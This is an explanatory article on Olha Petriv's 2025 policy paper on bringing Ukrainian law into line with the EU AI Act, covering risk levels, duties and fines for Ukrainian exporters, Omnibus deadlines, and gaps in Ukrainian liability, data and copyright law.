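# Olha Petriv on bringing Ukrainian law into line with the EU AI Act

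## Olha Petriv, the EU AI Act and Ukraine's candidacy

Olha Petriv is a Ukrainian lawyer who specialises in artificial intelligence (AI) and works at the Centre for Democracy and Rule of Law (CEDEM), a civil society organisation in Kyiv. Much of her public work concerns the rules Ukraine should adopt for AI and how closely they should follow those of the European Union (EU). The EU's general law on AI, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, usually known as the AI Act, came into force on 1 August 2024. The Act does not bind the Ukrainian state because Ukraine is outside the EU. But Ukraine has been a candidate for membership since June 2022, and a state that joins the EU becomes bound by EU law, including the AI Act.

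European Pravda's *What regulatory changes in AI should Ukraine prepare for?* (2026) put Ukraine's AI market at nearly $420 million in 2025, with more than 240 companies and over 6,100 specialists, and noted that a significant share of the sector already relies on exports or plans to. The EU AI Act matters to those firms well before accession because it also covers foreign companies that sell into the EU.

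### What the Act is and what candidacy requires

The Act follows what Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, calls a "risk-based logic", with stricter requirements for AI systems that pose higher risks and a ban on certain practices. Most of the duties fall on providers and deployers. A provider is the person or firm that develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it under its own name. A deployer is the person or organisation that uses the system in its professional work. If a Kyiv company sells CV-screening software under its own brand to an employer in Warsaw, the company is the provider, even if a contractor wrote all the code, and the employer is the deployer. Someone who tries the software for private purposes is neither.

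The EU legislates mainly through directives and regulations. A directive sets a result that each member state must achieve by writing its own national law, a process called transposition. A regulation applies directly in every member state, so a court in Vilnius can use it without waiting for the Lithuanian parliament. The AI Act is a regulation, so member states do not rewrite its definitions and duties as national law. They must still name supervisory authorities, set penalties and open at least one regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which firms test AI systems with a public authority before release.

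Ukraine is therefore engaged in approximation, which means changing national law to match EU law before membership makes EU law binding. "Transposition" is a loose word for this, because the Act is not a directive and Ukraine is not a member state. A member state must transpose a directive by a deadline, and the European Commission can take it to court if it doesn't. Ukraine has no such deadline for the AI Act and can adopt some parts before others. The Act "will automatically extend to Ukraine immediately after gaining membership", as Petriv and Spesyvtseva (2025) write in *International Approaches to AI Development and Principles of Responsibility for Use*, the policy paper that contains most of what Petriv has said on the subject. Ukrainian provisions that merely copy the Act will then be redundant, but a working supervisory authority, and firms and courts used to the rules, would still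 be useful after accession.

A candidate country, a state that the EU has accepted as an applicant, must adopt EU law before it joins. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's *Дорожня карта з регулювання ШІ в Україні*, the government's roadmap for regulating AI, states that Ukraine will sooner or later have to implement the AI Act as one of the conditions of European integration in the digital field. Petriv and Spesyvtseva describe the same process as "voluntary" and "currently not mandatory". They also base the case for the EU model on Ukraine's Association Agreement with the EU, though Ukraine signed that treaty in 2014, a decade before the Act existed. The two descriptions are compatible because Ukraine does not have to adopt the Act this year but cannot join the EU until it does. Ukraine can still decide the date, the order of the steps and how much to add of its own.

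### Petriv's part in the policy she assesses

Petriv helped make some of the policy she writes about. According to *Olha Petriv*, CEDEM's biography of her, she belongs to the AI Development Committee, an expert body under the Ministry of Digital Transformation. She contributed to its state recommendations on AI in the media, guidelines on AI and intellectual property, recommendations for AI developers, and what the biography calls the AI Development Roadmap. This is probably the regulation roadmap that the committee and the ministry presented in October 2023. According to the directory Ukrainian Law Firms, the roadmap's principles are that Ukraine should avoid being among the first to regulate, learn from other countries, and meanwhile give businesses tools to prepare for a future Ukrainian law and for the EU market. Petriv also sits on the working group that handles the ethical and legal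 side of Ukraine's national large language model, which the ministry is developing.

Petriv also works with the Council of Europe, a 46-member human rights organisation that is separate from the EU. She represents CEDEM at its Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which drafted the AI Convention, an international treaty on AI and human rights. The Council of Europe's *Ukrainian AI legal expert warns of growing disinformation threat* credits her with legal proposals on transparency, accountability and oversight that drew on Ukraine's experience of hybrid threats, hostile campaigns combining military and non-military means such as disinformation. Digital Watch's *Open Forum #16 AI and Disinformation Countering the Threats to Democratic Dialogue* also describes her as active in the negotiations. Neither account identifies a clause of the final treaty as hers, so her influence on the text is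 hard to measure.

In Ukraine, Petriv coordinates the self-regulation of AI companies. When 14 firms signed the Voluntary Code, a set of principles for ethical and responsible use of AI, in December 2024, dev.ua's *Grammarly, MacPaw, SoftServe, Preply and 10 other IT companies have signed* listed her as the contact for others wanting to join. In summer 2025, companies set up an organisation to monitor the commitments, with CEDEM and a trade body, the IT Ukraine Association, as its secretariat. In the association's *ITU Joins the Secretariat of Ukraine's First Self-Regulatory Organisation* (2025), Petriv said the whole process was initiated by CEDEM, the ministry and the AI committee, two of which she belongs to.

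According to Tkach, editor-in-chief of the Ukrainian outlet Vector, Petriv is also chief executive of her own startup, Mahaon, which has three co-founders and is developing a web platform that generates short educational videos in answer to children's questions. If Mahaon offered such an AI system in the EU under its own name, it would be a provider under the Act, and Petriv would have to comply with the law she recommends.

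Petriv and Spesyvtseva cite the roadmap, the Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine's later White Paper on AI regulation and the companies' memorandum of June 2025 as stages in Ukraine's progress. Their paper introduces Petriv only as a CEDEM lawyer and leaves out CEDEM's part in the memorandum. Her closeness to the process is a good reason to take her account seriously, but her favourable view of self-regulation is a participant's view and needs outside support. The paper does not simply defend the ministry's line, however. The 2024 White Paper, *Біла книга з регулювання ШІ в Україні*, promised an approach "without introducing mandatory regulation in the next 2-3 years". A year later Petriv and Spesyvtseva wrote that the state's primary task was already to develop a regulatory framework, above all on who answers for decisions that AI systems make or carry out.

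### The 2025 paper

The Ukrainian office of the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a German political foundation close to the Christian Democrats, published the paper in August 2025. It came out of a project in which the Centre for International Security, a Kyiv think tank, aimed to strengthen the analysis behind foreign policy decisions. Co-author Olena Spesyvtseva is a copyright and media lawyer at CEDEM. According to a disclaimer, the views are the two authors' alone.

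That origin helps explain the paper's structure. It runs to 17 pages, including the cover and contents. Two pages describe the EU's approach, two discuss the AI Act and Ukrainian legislation, one covers the AI Convention, and five cover US presidential orders, bills in Congress, state laws, the agencies that share oversight, and the Pentagon's use of generative AI. The authors write that the EU has chosen broad rules for AI as a whole, while Congress and the states legislate on particular harms, such as sexualised deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings) or the cloning of an artist's voice. They see drawbacks in the American approach, chiefly abrupt changes of policy between presidents and a "compliance puzzle" for companies that face different rules in different states. They conclude that Ukraine "should find a golden mean".

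The paper ends with ten recommendations, and several of them name a foreign model.

| No. | Recommendation | Model named |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A national AI strategy | None |
| 2 | A comprehensive regulatory framework, with education for citizens and business | None |
| 3 | Harmonisation with the AI Act, particularly on risk classification, transparency, information for users, safety and the responsibility of providers and developers | EU |
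| 4 | Recommendations on managing AI risk, first of all for national security bodies | US: risk framework of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) |
| 5 | Human control over critical AI decisions, with a ban on full autonomy in critical scenarios | None |
| 6 | An independent AI ethics body, and a Coordination Council on AI under the Cabinet of Ministers | US: White House Office of Science and Technology Policy |
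| 7 | Investment through public-private partnerships and support for startups and research | None |
| 8 | A part in drafting international AI standards | Council of Europe and EU |
| 9 | Shared computing power for scientists and security institutions | US: National AI Research Resource |
| 10 | Compulsory disclosure of AI or deepfakes in political campaigning | US: Texas and Virginia |

Only the third item calls for harmonisation with the AI Act, while four take an American model. The count is a little misleading, because the third item would require far more legislation than a computing pilot or an amendment to the Electoral Code. It still shows how much the authors focused on matters other than the Act.

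National security is the largest of these. The fourth, fifth, sixth and ninth recommendations wholly or partly concern security bodies, and the paper opens with the observation that security needs have driven AI development from the start. This emphasis is natural for a country at war, but it means the paper covers a subject that other Ukrainian documents avoid. The Voluntary Code does not cover national security or defence, and Mezha's *Ethical implementation of AI* reports that the digital minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, said the White Paper's proposals would not apply to the military sphere.

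The AI Act offers limited help here because it exempts systems built and used solely for military, defence or national security purposes. Petriv and Spesyvtseva explain the exemption correctly, and add that a system loses it when someone also uses it for civilian purposes or law enforcement. But their recommendations treat checking people at the border as a matter of national security, although the Act lists migration and border control among its high-risk uses. If Ukraine's border service followed the paper's advice and adopted the voluntary American framework, it could find on accession that the Act's binding rules cover parts of its work.

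The sixth recommendation has a different weakness. It calls for an independent body to watch over human rights in the use of AI, and proposes "in particular" a Coordination Council with a security mandate. The members would come from two ministries, the Security Service, Defence Intelligence, the cybersecurity centre and the Academy of Sciences, with no place for the parliamentary human rights commissioner or civil society. Such a council might coordinate agencies well, but it is hard to see how it would be independent of them.

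The paper discusses two Ukrainian statutes, on copyright and on personal data, and proposes a change to a third, the Electoral Code. It does not compare Ukrainian law with the EU AI Act article by article, and it cites no article of the Act by number. Academic work such as *Adaptation of Ukrainian Legislation* (2025) is more systematic. That study, published in a law journal of Karazin University in Kharkiv, aims to identify the main obstacles to adapting Ukrainian law and to propose directions for harmonisation.

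The paper also gets some details wrong. It gives the Act 12 chapters and places sandboxes in the fifth, but the Act has 13 and sandboxes are in the sixth. A more serious mistake concerns M-24-10, an American memorandum on how federal agencies should manage AI. The paper dates it to two months after President Trump's deregulatory order of January 2025 and presents it as a correction to that order. The Biden administration actually issued it in March 2024, and the Trump administration replaced it in April 2025. The broader point that American policy swings between presidents still holds, but this example of it is wrong. A legislator could use the paper's priorities but would need to check the law elsewhere.

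### A European law with American tools

Petriv and Spesyvtseva argue that Ukraine should use the EU model as the reference for its law, borrow practical instruments from the United States, and begin before EU membership obliges it to. They put the EU first because Ukraine intends to join it and because they regard it as the world's leader in digital regulation, citing its 2016 data protection law. They look to American experience for ways to encourage innovation and for tools that an agency can adopt without waiting for parliament. For example, Ukraine would translate the NIST framework, issue it as a voluntary national standard, recommend it to public bodies, and then make it a condition of state contracts for AI systems. They call this mix of voluntary standards, targeted legislation and coordination between agencies a "combined approach", and hope it will leave room for innovation without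 leaving gaps in critical sectors.

There is little evidence of Petriv's views on the Act beyond the 2025 paper, which refers readers to a CEDEM analysis for a fuller account of the Act's provisions. Her other public statements mostly concern related subjects. At the UN's Internet Governance Forum in Norway in June 2025, she spoke about disinformation and teaching children, and called self-regulation "a crucial step", according to the Council of Europe. Her comments to the IT Ukraine Association that summer concerned the companies' initiative. She appears to have published nothing on the Act in 2026.

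Ukrainian policy has moved since Petriv and Spesyvtseva wrote, when there was no bill to comment on. The Ministry of Digital Transformation of Ukraine had begun a project with European Commission support in July 2025 to align the national approach with the Act, and the first workshops in October drew more than 150 participants, according to its *AI regulation* (2025). By March 2026, *Introduction of artificial intelligence (AI) technologies into the work process* (2026), from the Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada, described a gradual move from "soft law" (non-binding guidance) to a national law that complies with the Act. A working group met for the first time in June to prepare that law, according to sud.ua's *Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine Will Have Its Own Legal Framework*.

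## Risk levels and the duties of Ukrainian firms selling into the EU

Ukraine is still preparing its own AI law, but a Ukrainian firm that sells an AI system in the EU must already follow the EU AI Act. The firm's duties depend mainly on the system's purpose. Petriv and Spesyvtseva divide systems into four levels: prohibited, high-risk, limited-risk, and minimal-risk or risk-free. They say little about the legal consequences of each level, which the Act sets out.

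### The four levels

No one may sell or use a prohibited system in the EU, however well its maker documents it. Petriv and Spesyvtseva give the example of a system that pushes people into decisions by influencing them below the level of consciousness. The European Commission (2025) gives a more ordinary example, software that detects employees' emotions at work, which the Act allows only for medical or safety reasons.

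In July 2026 the European Union added to the Act's list of bans through a regulation known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. The new bans, which took effect on 2 December 2026, cover systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. They can apply to a general image editor even if its makers never intended it to produce such images, as long as users could foreseeably and repeatedly generate them and the product lacks adequate safeguards.

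High-risk systems are legal if they meet set requirements. Some are safety components of products that EU law already regulates and requires a third party to assess, such as medical devices. Others have a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III of the Act, such as recruitment, exam grading, credit scoring or border control.

Limited-risk systems carry transparency duties. For example, a chatbot must make clear to people that they are dealing with a machine. Petriv gives no example of minimal risk, but a spam filter is the usual one. Its provider has no product requirements to meet and only has to support AI literacy among its staff, as every provider and deployer must.

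The four-level scheme is a simplification because the levels can overlap. For example, a recruitment system that interviews applicants by chat is high-risk, and applicants must also be told that they are talking to a machine. General-purpose models, such as the large language models behind many chatbots, are not part of the scheme and are covered in a separate chapter of the Act.

The paper is wrong about biometric identification, which means recognising a person by comparing features such as the face or gait with a database. According to the paper, the Act prohibits any processing of personal data for this purpose, except in law enforcement. The actual ban is much narrower and applies to the police, who may not use live remote identification in public places except in a few cases, such as the search for an abducted child. Other remote identification is high-risk wherever EU or national law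 permits it, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, part of an unofficial online edition of the Act. The recitals (explanatory paragraphs) of the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) also exclude systems that only confirm that people are who they claim to be, such as the face check that unlocks a phone.

The mistake may come from another recital, which restates the general ban in EU data protection law on processing biometric data outside law enforcement. A Ukrainian firm that took the paper's sentence literally might abandon a lawful product, or offer live face recognition to a police force that is not allowed to use it.

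### Who counts as responsible

Petriv and Spesyvtseva stress that responsibility for placing a high-risk system on the market lies with the provider, whether or not the provider designed it. Many Ukrainian technology firms work as contractors in such cases. For example, a Lviv studio might build a credit-scoring system that a German company sells under its own brand.

The studio would not be the provider, but it would still have obligations. The Act requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information, technical access and help that the suppliers will give. The Omnibus made it possible to fine providers and other "operators" for breaching this duty, though a subcontractor that supplies only a component may not count as an operator under the Act.

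The paper also cites scholars who argue that responsibility under the Act lacks an "imperative character" and that its prohibition of discrimination is only implicit. The first criticism is hard to reconcile with the Act's binding duties and heavy fines. It makes more sense as a point about compensation, because the Act leaves injured people's claims for damages to product liability and other law. The second is fairer, since the Act addresses discrimination largely by requiring providers of high-risk systems to look for bias in their data and correct it.

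### Military products with civilian customers

The Act excludes military and national security systems only when they are sold or used "exclusively" for those purposes, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 2*. Petriv and Spesyvtseva write that anyone who also uses such a system for civilian or police purposes must make it comply with the Act.

Their explanation fits a system that a user diverts from its original purpose. But a firm that markets one product to both an army and a police force has not placed it on the market exclusively for defence, so the firm itself must comply, as the provider, from the first sale in the EU.

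Many Ukrainian firms could face this, because they have developed military products during the war that might also find civilian buyers. Suppose a Kharkiv company makes software that recognises faces in drone footage. If it sells only to armed forces, the Act does not apply. If it also offers the software to a Polish police force, it is selling a remote biometric identification system. The Act treats such a system as at least high-risk and, in most cases, bans police from using it live in public places. The army's use stays outside the Act either way.

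A system that loses the exclusion is not automatically high-risk. Software that assesses shell damage for soldiers and crop damage for farmers could come under the Act while its maker has almost no duties. For some hardware, most of the rules will be in other laws. The Omnibus moved machinery out of the Act's full high-risk regime, and the Commission must now write matching AI requirements into EU machinery law, to apply by 2 August 2028. A company that wants to sell demining robots to humanitarian customers would therefore need to keep track of both the Act and EU machinery law.

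The authors do not discuss how this affects a firm's engineering. A company that trains a model for the front line may keep few records of its data, or may hold data it cannot show to a foreign authority. If it later wants to sell the model for a high-risk civilian use, it will need documentation that is hard to reconstruct. A firm with civilian plans therefore has good reason to keep records from the start.

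### How the Act reaches a firm in Kyiv

The Act covers foreign firms that sell into the EU. It also covers providers and deployers outside the EU when people use their system's output inside it, so firms cannot avoid the Act just by running their software elsewhere. For example, if a Kyiv firm used recruitment software on its own servers in Ukraine to rank applicants and emailed the list to an employer in Warsaw, the Act would apply because the employer uses the ranking in Poland.

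The Act's scope is less clear when output reaches the EU by accident. *The EU AI Act's extra-territorial scope part 2* (2024), an article in the journal *Data Protection Ireland*, compares a recital, which refers to output "intended to be used" in the EU, with Article 2, which refers to output "used" there. If a Kyiv firm writes a report for a Ukrainian client, who forwards it to a Berlin office without telling the firm, the recital suggests that the firm is outside the Act, but Article 2 suggests that it is inside. Articles have legal force that recitals lack, so a cautious firm would state in its contracts where clients may use the output.

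An EU authority might struggle to collect a fine in Ukraine, but it can keep a product off the EU market. Friedl (2025), writing for the law firm Taylor Wessing, gives the example of a foreign provider that fails to appoint a representative in the EU. If the provider does not correct this, the authorities must restrict or prohibit its AI system, and they may also impose a fine.

### What the provider of a high-risk system must do

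Petriv and Spesyvtseva mention data management, transparency and cybersecurity among the provider's obligations but do not set out the steps the Act requires. Suppose a Kyiv firm with 30 employees and an annual worldwide turnover of €4 million licenses a CV-ranking tool to an employer in Warsaw.

The Kyiv firm first has to classify its tool. Annex III covers systems for recruiting or selecting people, and the law firm Addleshaw Goddard lists CV screening among the uses the annex names. The Act exempts some listed systems, including those that perform a narrow procedural task or only prepare for a human assessment. The Kyiv firm might argue that its tool only prepares for the recruiter's decision.

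That argument would probably fail. The European Commission concludes that no exemption applies to a similar tool, which filters profiles and produces a shortlist, because it materially influences the outcome. *High-risk AI systems*, guidance from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, adds that a listed system is always high-risk if it profiles people, that is, automatically evaluates personal characteristics such as their likely performance at work. A CV-ranking tool does more or less this.

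| Step | Duty under the Act | What the Kyiv firm might do |
|---|---|---|
| Classify | Check the system against the bans and the high-risk list | Record that ranking applicants is a listed use |
| Manage risk | Identify and reduce foreseeable risks throughout the system's life | Test whether the tool marks down career breaks |
| Govern data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and look for bias | Check whether past hiring decisions in the training data favoured men |
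| Document | Keep a technical file and give the deployer instructions | Describe the tool's design, data, accuracy and limits |
| Log | Make the system record events automatically | Store when each ranking ran and which version produced it |
| Allow human oversight | Let people understand, override and stop the system | Let recruiters see what drove a ranking and change it |
| Assess conformity | Show that the system meets the requirements and sign a declaration | Carry out and sign its own assessment |
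| Appoint a representative | Give a person or firm in the EU a written mandate | Hire a compliance firm in Warsaw |
| Register | Enter the provider and the system in an EU database | Register before the first licence |

The firm must also make the tool accurate and secure enough for its purpose, run a quality management system and monitor the tool after sale. Under the Omnibus, small and medium-sized firms may use a simplified form for the technical file and a simpler quality system. Signing Ukraine's Voluntary Code does not fulfil any of these duties, though it may help a firm prepare for them.

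Petriv and Spesyvtseva also give the wrong impression of the conformity assessment when they write that the Act introduces "mandatory certification" for biometric identification, critical infrastructure, and educational or professional assessment. The Act requires an assessment in all of these areas, but "certification" suggests that an outside body must approve the system. According to the Omnibus, biometric systems are currently the only ones in Annex III that can involve an outside assessor. Providers in the other areas assess their own systems, as the Kyiv firm would. Lawyer Vitaliy Kulinich more accurately told Ukrainian companies that providers assess conformity and outside bodies do so "in certain cases", according to the IT Ukraine Association's summary of his talk, *Key Points of the ITU Legal Talks ‘The AI Act’* (2025). A Ukrainian firm that believed the stricter version might budget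 for a certificate it does not need, or give up on the EU market.

Appointing a representative is the only step in the table that EU competitors do not have to take. Under *Article 22* in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, the representative checks that the provider has drawn up the declaration and technical file and carried out the assessment, keeps the papers available for ten years, and answers to the authorities. It must end the mandate and inform the authorities if it has reason to think that the provider is breaking the Act. Because authorities can also fine representatives, a careful one will probably want to see the Kyiv firm's file before signing.

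The Warsaw employer has separate duties as the deployer. It must follow the instructions, put competent people in charge of oversight and tell applicants that it is using the tool.

### Fines and costs

A provider that breaches its high-risk duties faces a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher figure for large companies and the lower one for small and medium-sized firms, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Chapter XII*. With a turnover of €4 million, the Kyiv firm would therefore pay at most €120,000 for such a breach. Its maximum fine would be €280,000 (7%) for a prohibited practice and €40,000 (1%) for giving the authorities false or incomplete information. If the firm belonged to a large group, it might not count as small, and the ceiling for breaching high-risk duties could be €15 million or more.

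Compliance may cost more than the fine. In January 2026, European Pravda reported a rough estimate by Stanislav Yukhymenko of the Institute for Economic Research and Policy Consulting, a Kyiv think tank. Yukhymenko calculated that if 10–15% of Ukrainian AI companies develop high-risk models, they could together spend tens of millions of euros on compliance over three to five years. The sector has about 240 companies, so that share would be 24 to 36 firms. Even if the total were only €20 million, split among 36 firms, each would spend about €555,000, or €111,000 a year over five years. That annual amount is close to the maximum fine in the example.

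These figures are rough because the 10–15% is an assumption and the estimate predates the relief for small firms. They still suggest that the fine alone gives a small exporter little reason to comply, and that the risk of losing the EU market matters more. For most Ukrainian AI companies, whose products are not high-risk, Yukhymenko expects the burden to be mainly organisational and legal, "less about money and more about discipline and time".

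### The duties for a chatbot

If the same firm sold a customer-service chatbot instead, it could skip nearly every step in the table. It would have to design the chatbot so that customers know they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious. For a simple chatbot that picks from prewritten answers, that is the only product requirement.

If a chatbot writes its own answers, its provider must also mark the generated text in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. A breach of either duty falls under the same 3% ceiling as a high-risk breach, so the maximum fine would again be €120,000.

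Petriv and Spesyvtseva omit the duty to mark AI-generated text. Their summary of the transparency rules refers to image, audio and video content, which closely matches the opening article of the Commission's original 2021 proposal. They probably relied on notes or an older summary based on that proposal, which would also explain their wrong chapter numbers. The fifth of the proposal's 12 main divisions covered sandboxes, while the fifth chapter of the final Act covers general-purpose AI models, as the chapter list in the European Commission's *Article 101* shows. The wrong chapter numbers are harmless, but the omission could lead a Ukrainian firm with a text generator to overlook a duty that already applies.

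### When the duties start

The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, largely because the technical standards and national authorities that firms needed were behind schedule. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, the EU published the final text on 24 July 2026, nine days before most high-risk duties would have started. The current dates below come from the official text and match the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*.

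| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original bans and the AI literacy duty |
| 2 August 2025 | Duties for providers of general-purpose models |
| 2 August 2026 | Disclosure by chatbots, and marking of generated content by new systems |
| 2 December 2026 | The new bans on sexual content, and marking by systems already on the market before August 2026 |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for Annex III uses, such as recruitment |
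| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

As of December 2026, the chatbot's duties are in force and those of the CV-ranking tool are a year away. The Omnibus did not postpone the disclosure duty for systems that interact with people, as the Slovenian regulator AKOS confirms on its page *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*. Older Ukrainian guidance can contain outdated dates. Kulinich's talk of November 2025 gave August 2026 and August 2027 as the start of the high-risk duties, which was correct then but no longer is. Petriv and Spesyvtseva give no date for these duties, and the only deadline in their summary, August 2026 for national sandboxes, has been postponed by a year.

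The Omnibus postpones the sections of the Act on classification, requirements and provider duties, but not the section that contains conformity assessment and registration. This should make no practical difference, because until the classification rules apply, there are no high-risk systems to assess or register.

If the Kyiv firm lawfully supplies its tool in the EU before 2 December 2027, it can also keep selling the same model without meeting the high-risk requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same. A private employer's CV-ranking tool has no such deadline, but a firm that regularly retrains or rebuilds its product may not keep the exemption for long.

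## The gaps Petriv finds in Ukrainian law

If the Kyiv firm sold its CV-ranking tool only to Ukrainian employers, it would have almost none of these duties. No Ukrainian statute would require it to check the tool's training data for bias or to let recruiters override a ranking. Petriv and Spesyvtseva look for gaps in areas where AI already causes legal problems, such as liability, personal data, copyright and elections. EU membership will require some of the remedies they propose, but others have no basis in EU law.

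### No general law on AI

Petriv and Spesyvtseva call for a "comprehensive regulatory framework". Ukraine's closest equivalent is the government's December 2020 Concept of AI development, whose principles are only advisory. *AI laws and regulation in Ukraine*, a guide by the international law firm CMS, confirms that no dedicated AI law is in force. Statutes on personal data, cybersecurity, cloud services, copyright and information apply instead. A government action plan requires the digital ministry to send the Cabinet a bill in the last quarter of 2026.

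Some public bodies have written their own rules in the meantime. In a 2026 study of how Ukraine could implement the Act, the Research Service of the Verkhovna Rada cites the Supreme Court's administrative staff and the National Defence University as examples. It notes that such rules bind only the organisation that adopts them, so they don't help a job applicant rejected by a private employer's software.

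A new law would also need a new definition of AI. The Concept defines AI as a set of information technologies that performs complex tasks and can create its own knowledge bases and decision models. The Act defines it as a machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions or decisions. The Research Service regards the Concept's definition as groundwork for harmonisation, but a law that kept it might exclude simple scoring models that the Act covers.

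### Liability and the AI Convention

Petriv and Spesyvtseva consider liability for what AI systems decide or do the most urgent gap. They want the law to separate the obligations of developer, provider, user and state. Suppose a hospital uses diagnostic software that misses a tumour. The patient might blame the hospital, the company that sold the software, the team that trained the model or, if a ministry ordered its use, the state. According to *Legal Framework for Artificial Intelligence in Ukraine*, an academic article on the law as it stood in early 2026, only general civil, information and administrative law governs such cases. The 2020 Concept places responsibility on those who develop, introduce or use AI, but does not divide it among them.

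Adopting the AI Act would fill only part of this gap, because the Act leaves the patient's compensation to other laws. In the EU, much of that compensation comes under a new Product Liability Directive, which makes manufacturers liable for defective software, including AI, without proof of fault. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. Petriv and Spesyvtseva do not mention this directive, although the EU adopted it in 2024. If Ukraine harmonised its law with the AI Act alone, much of what they call the state's main task would remain unfinished.

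They rely instead on the AI Convention, the Council of Europe treaty that Petriv followed as CEDEM's representative. The Convention requires states to ensure accountability for harm to human rights, democracy and the rule of law throughout an AI system's life, from design and testing to use and retirement. Its explanatory report suggests civil and criminal liability, court and administrative measures, and procedures for challenging decisions by public bodies. It also calls for a clear division of responsibility and a way to trace who did what. In the hospital example, records would have to show who trained the model, who approved it and who acted on its result.

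The Convention lets each state choose how to meet its obligations. Bilyk (2025), in *Ukraine Signs AI Convention*, explains that it creates no direct liability for companies but obliges Ukraine to give people remedies when AI violates their rights. Bilyk, who heads the AI practice at the law firm Juscutum, adds that it "absolutely" applies to business. This slightly overstates its reach, because a state must apply the Convention to public authorities and companies acting for them but may address the same risks from other companies through different measures.

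Petriv and Spesyvtseva write that Ukraine "must" develop a regulatory framework because it "joined" the Convention in 2025, but Ukraine only signed it that May. Komersant Ukrainian's *Security and transparency* (2025), reporting the digital ministry's announcement, noted that the treaty would take effect after the Verkhovna Rada, Ukraine's parliament, ratified it. In June 2026 the Ministry of Digital Transformation still described the Convention as signed, which suggests that parliament had not ratified it by then. A state that has only signed a treaty must not defeat its purpose, but does not yet have to carry it out. The Convention is therefore a good reason for a liability law, but not the binding obligation that Petriv and Spesyvtseva describe.

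### Personal data

Petriv and Spesyvtseva say the Law on Personal Data Protection must include rules on how AI systems collect, store, use and transfer data. They also want requirements for automated processing, security guarantees when public bodies use AI, and a ban on biometric identification "without special permission". Most of the EU rules on these matters are in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which still applies alongside the AI Act. For example, the GDPR generally protects people from decisions that software makes alone and that have legal or similarly serious effects. Where it allows such decisions, people can usually ask for human review.

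Ukraine's data protection law dates from 2010 and follows a 1995 EU directive that the GDPR has replaced. It already addresses AI in part, by giving people a right to protection from automated decisions with legal consequences and by restricting the processing of biometric data. But the provision on automated decisions is a single line and doesn't explain how someone could obtain a human review.

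Parliament has had a replacement bill, No. 8153, since October 2022, but Petriv and Spesyvtseva do not mention it. According to SUD.UA's *No one will be able to approach you with a camera* (2026), the bill covers automated decisions, defines biometric data, requires organisations to report data breaches within 72 hours and introduces a new system of fines. It would supply much of what Petriv and Spesyvtseva ask for, though it is not specifically about AI.

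The bill has moved slowly. After it passed its first reading, the Verkhovna Rada human rights committee (2025) asked parliament in December 2025 to approve special arrangements for preparing the second. In June 2026, the working group due to finalise the text had not yet met, according to ZMINA's *Ukraine to establish new personal data protection agency* (2026). The European Commission found in its 2025 enlargement report that Ukraine had made "no progress" in aligning this area of law, according to EMPR.media's *Ukraine Made No Progress on Personal Data Protection Despite EU Requirements*.

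Data protection reform is a firmer condition of EU membership than any AI-specific requirement. Practice Source's *List of EU requirements for Ukraine’s accession*, which reproduces a report from February 2026, lists a data protection law in line with EU law among the benchmarks Ukraine must meet even if the EU speeds up accession. The Research Service also warns that without such a law, a Ukrainian AI law could formally match the Act and still fail to protect people.

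The proposal to require a permit for biometrics goes further than EU law. A permit makes sense for police face recognition, which the Act allows only under strict conditions and usually with prior authorisation. But under the GDPR, a bank can check a customer's face with the customer's explicit consent, without an authority's permission. The proposed wording would apply to both cases unless lawmakers limited it to identifying people from a database.

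### Copyright

Petriv and Spesyvtseva point out that Ukraine's copyright law regulates the use of AI output. They also repeat the principle from the Act's recitals that developers need the rights holder's permission to train AI on protected works unless an exception applies.

Ukrainian law is unusually specific about AI output. The copyright law of December 2022 protects "non-original objects generated by computer programs", in CMS's words, meaning objects that a program produces without a person's direct involvement. Whoever owns or licenses the program gets a special right in these objects for 25 years. If a person makes a work using software as a tool, ordinary copyright can apply instead. The AI Act contains no equivalent right and does not require Ukraine to remove this one. The paper does not mention the Ukrainian right, even though its co-author Spesyvtseva is a copyright lawyer.

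Training data matters more for harmonisation. EU copyright law has an exception for text and data mining, which lets companies copy works they can lawfully access and analyse them by computer unless the rights holder has opted out. The Act requires providers of general-purpose models to have a policy for respecting opt-outs and to publish a summary of their training content. The policy duty applies to any such model on the EU market, even one trained in Kyiv. Petriv and Spesyvtseva identify the right subject, but they do not say whether Ukraine should adopt the same exception or opt-out, and they propose no remedy specific enough to legislate.

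### Independent oversight

To protect human rights, Petriv and Spesyvtseva propose an independent AI ethics body or a unit within an existing institution. Neither the Act nor the Convention requires a body of that name. The Act requires a market surveillance authority, which checks products already on sale and can order their withdrawal, and gives existing human rights bodies access to the documents of high-risk systems. The Convention requires independent oversight with enough powers and resources, which a state can assign to an existing institution.

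In Ukraine, the digital ministry makes AI policy, a state communications service handles cybersecurity, and the parliamentary human rights commissioner (ombudsman) supervises personal data. Yulia Derkachenko, the ombudsman's representative for information rights, told a conference in May 2026 that the supervisory role is "not a natural one" for the office. In 2025, the office received 2,254 appeals about the right to privacy, according to ZMINA.

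Another bill, No. 6177, would move this supervision to a National Commission for Personal Data Protection and Access to Public Information. The government planned for the commission to start work by the end of 2026. Petriv's colleague Ihor Rozkladai, the deputy director of CEDEM, expects that setting it up will be extremely hard, partly because of the cost. Tetiana Avdieieva, a member of the ministry's AI committee, doubts that Ukraine can find enough people who know both European law and the technology. A separate ethics body would compete with the commission for the same money and specialists, so the authors' alternative, a unit within an existing institution, is more practical.

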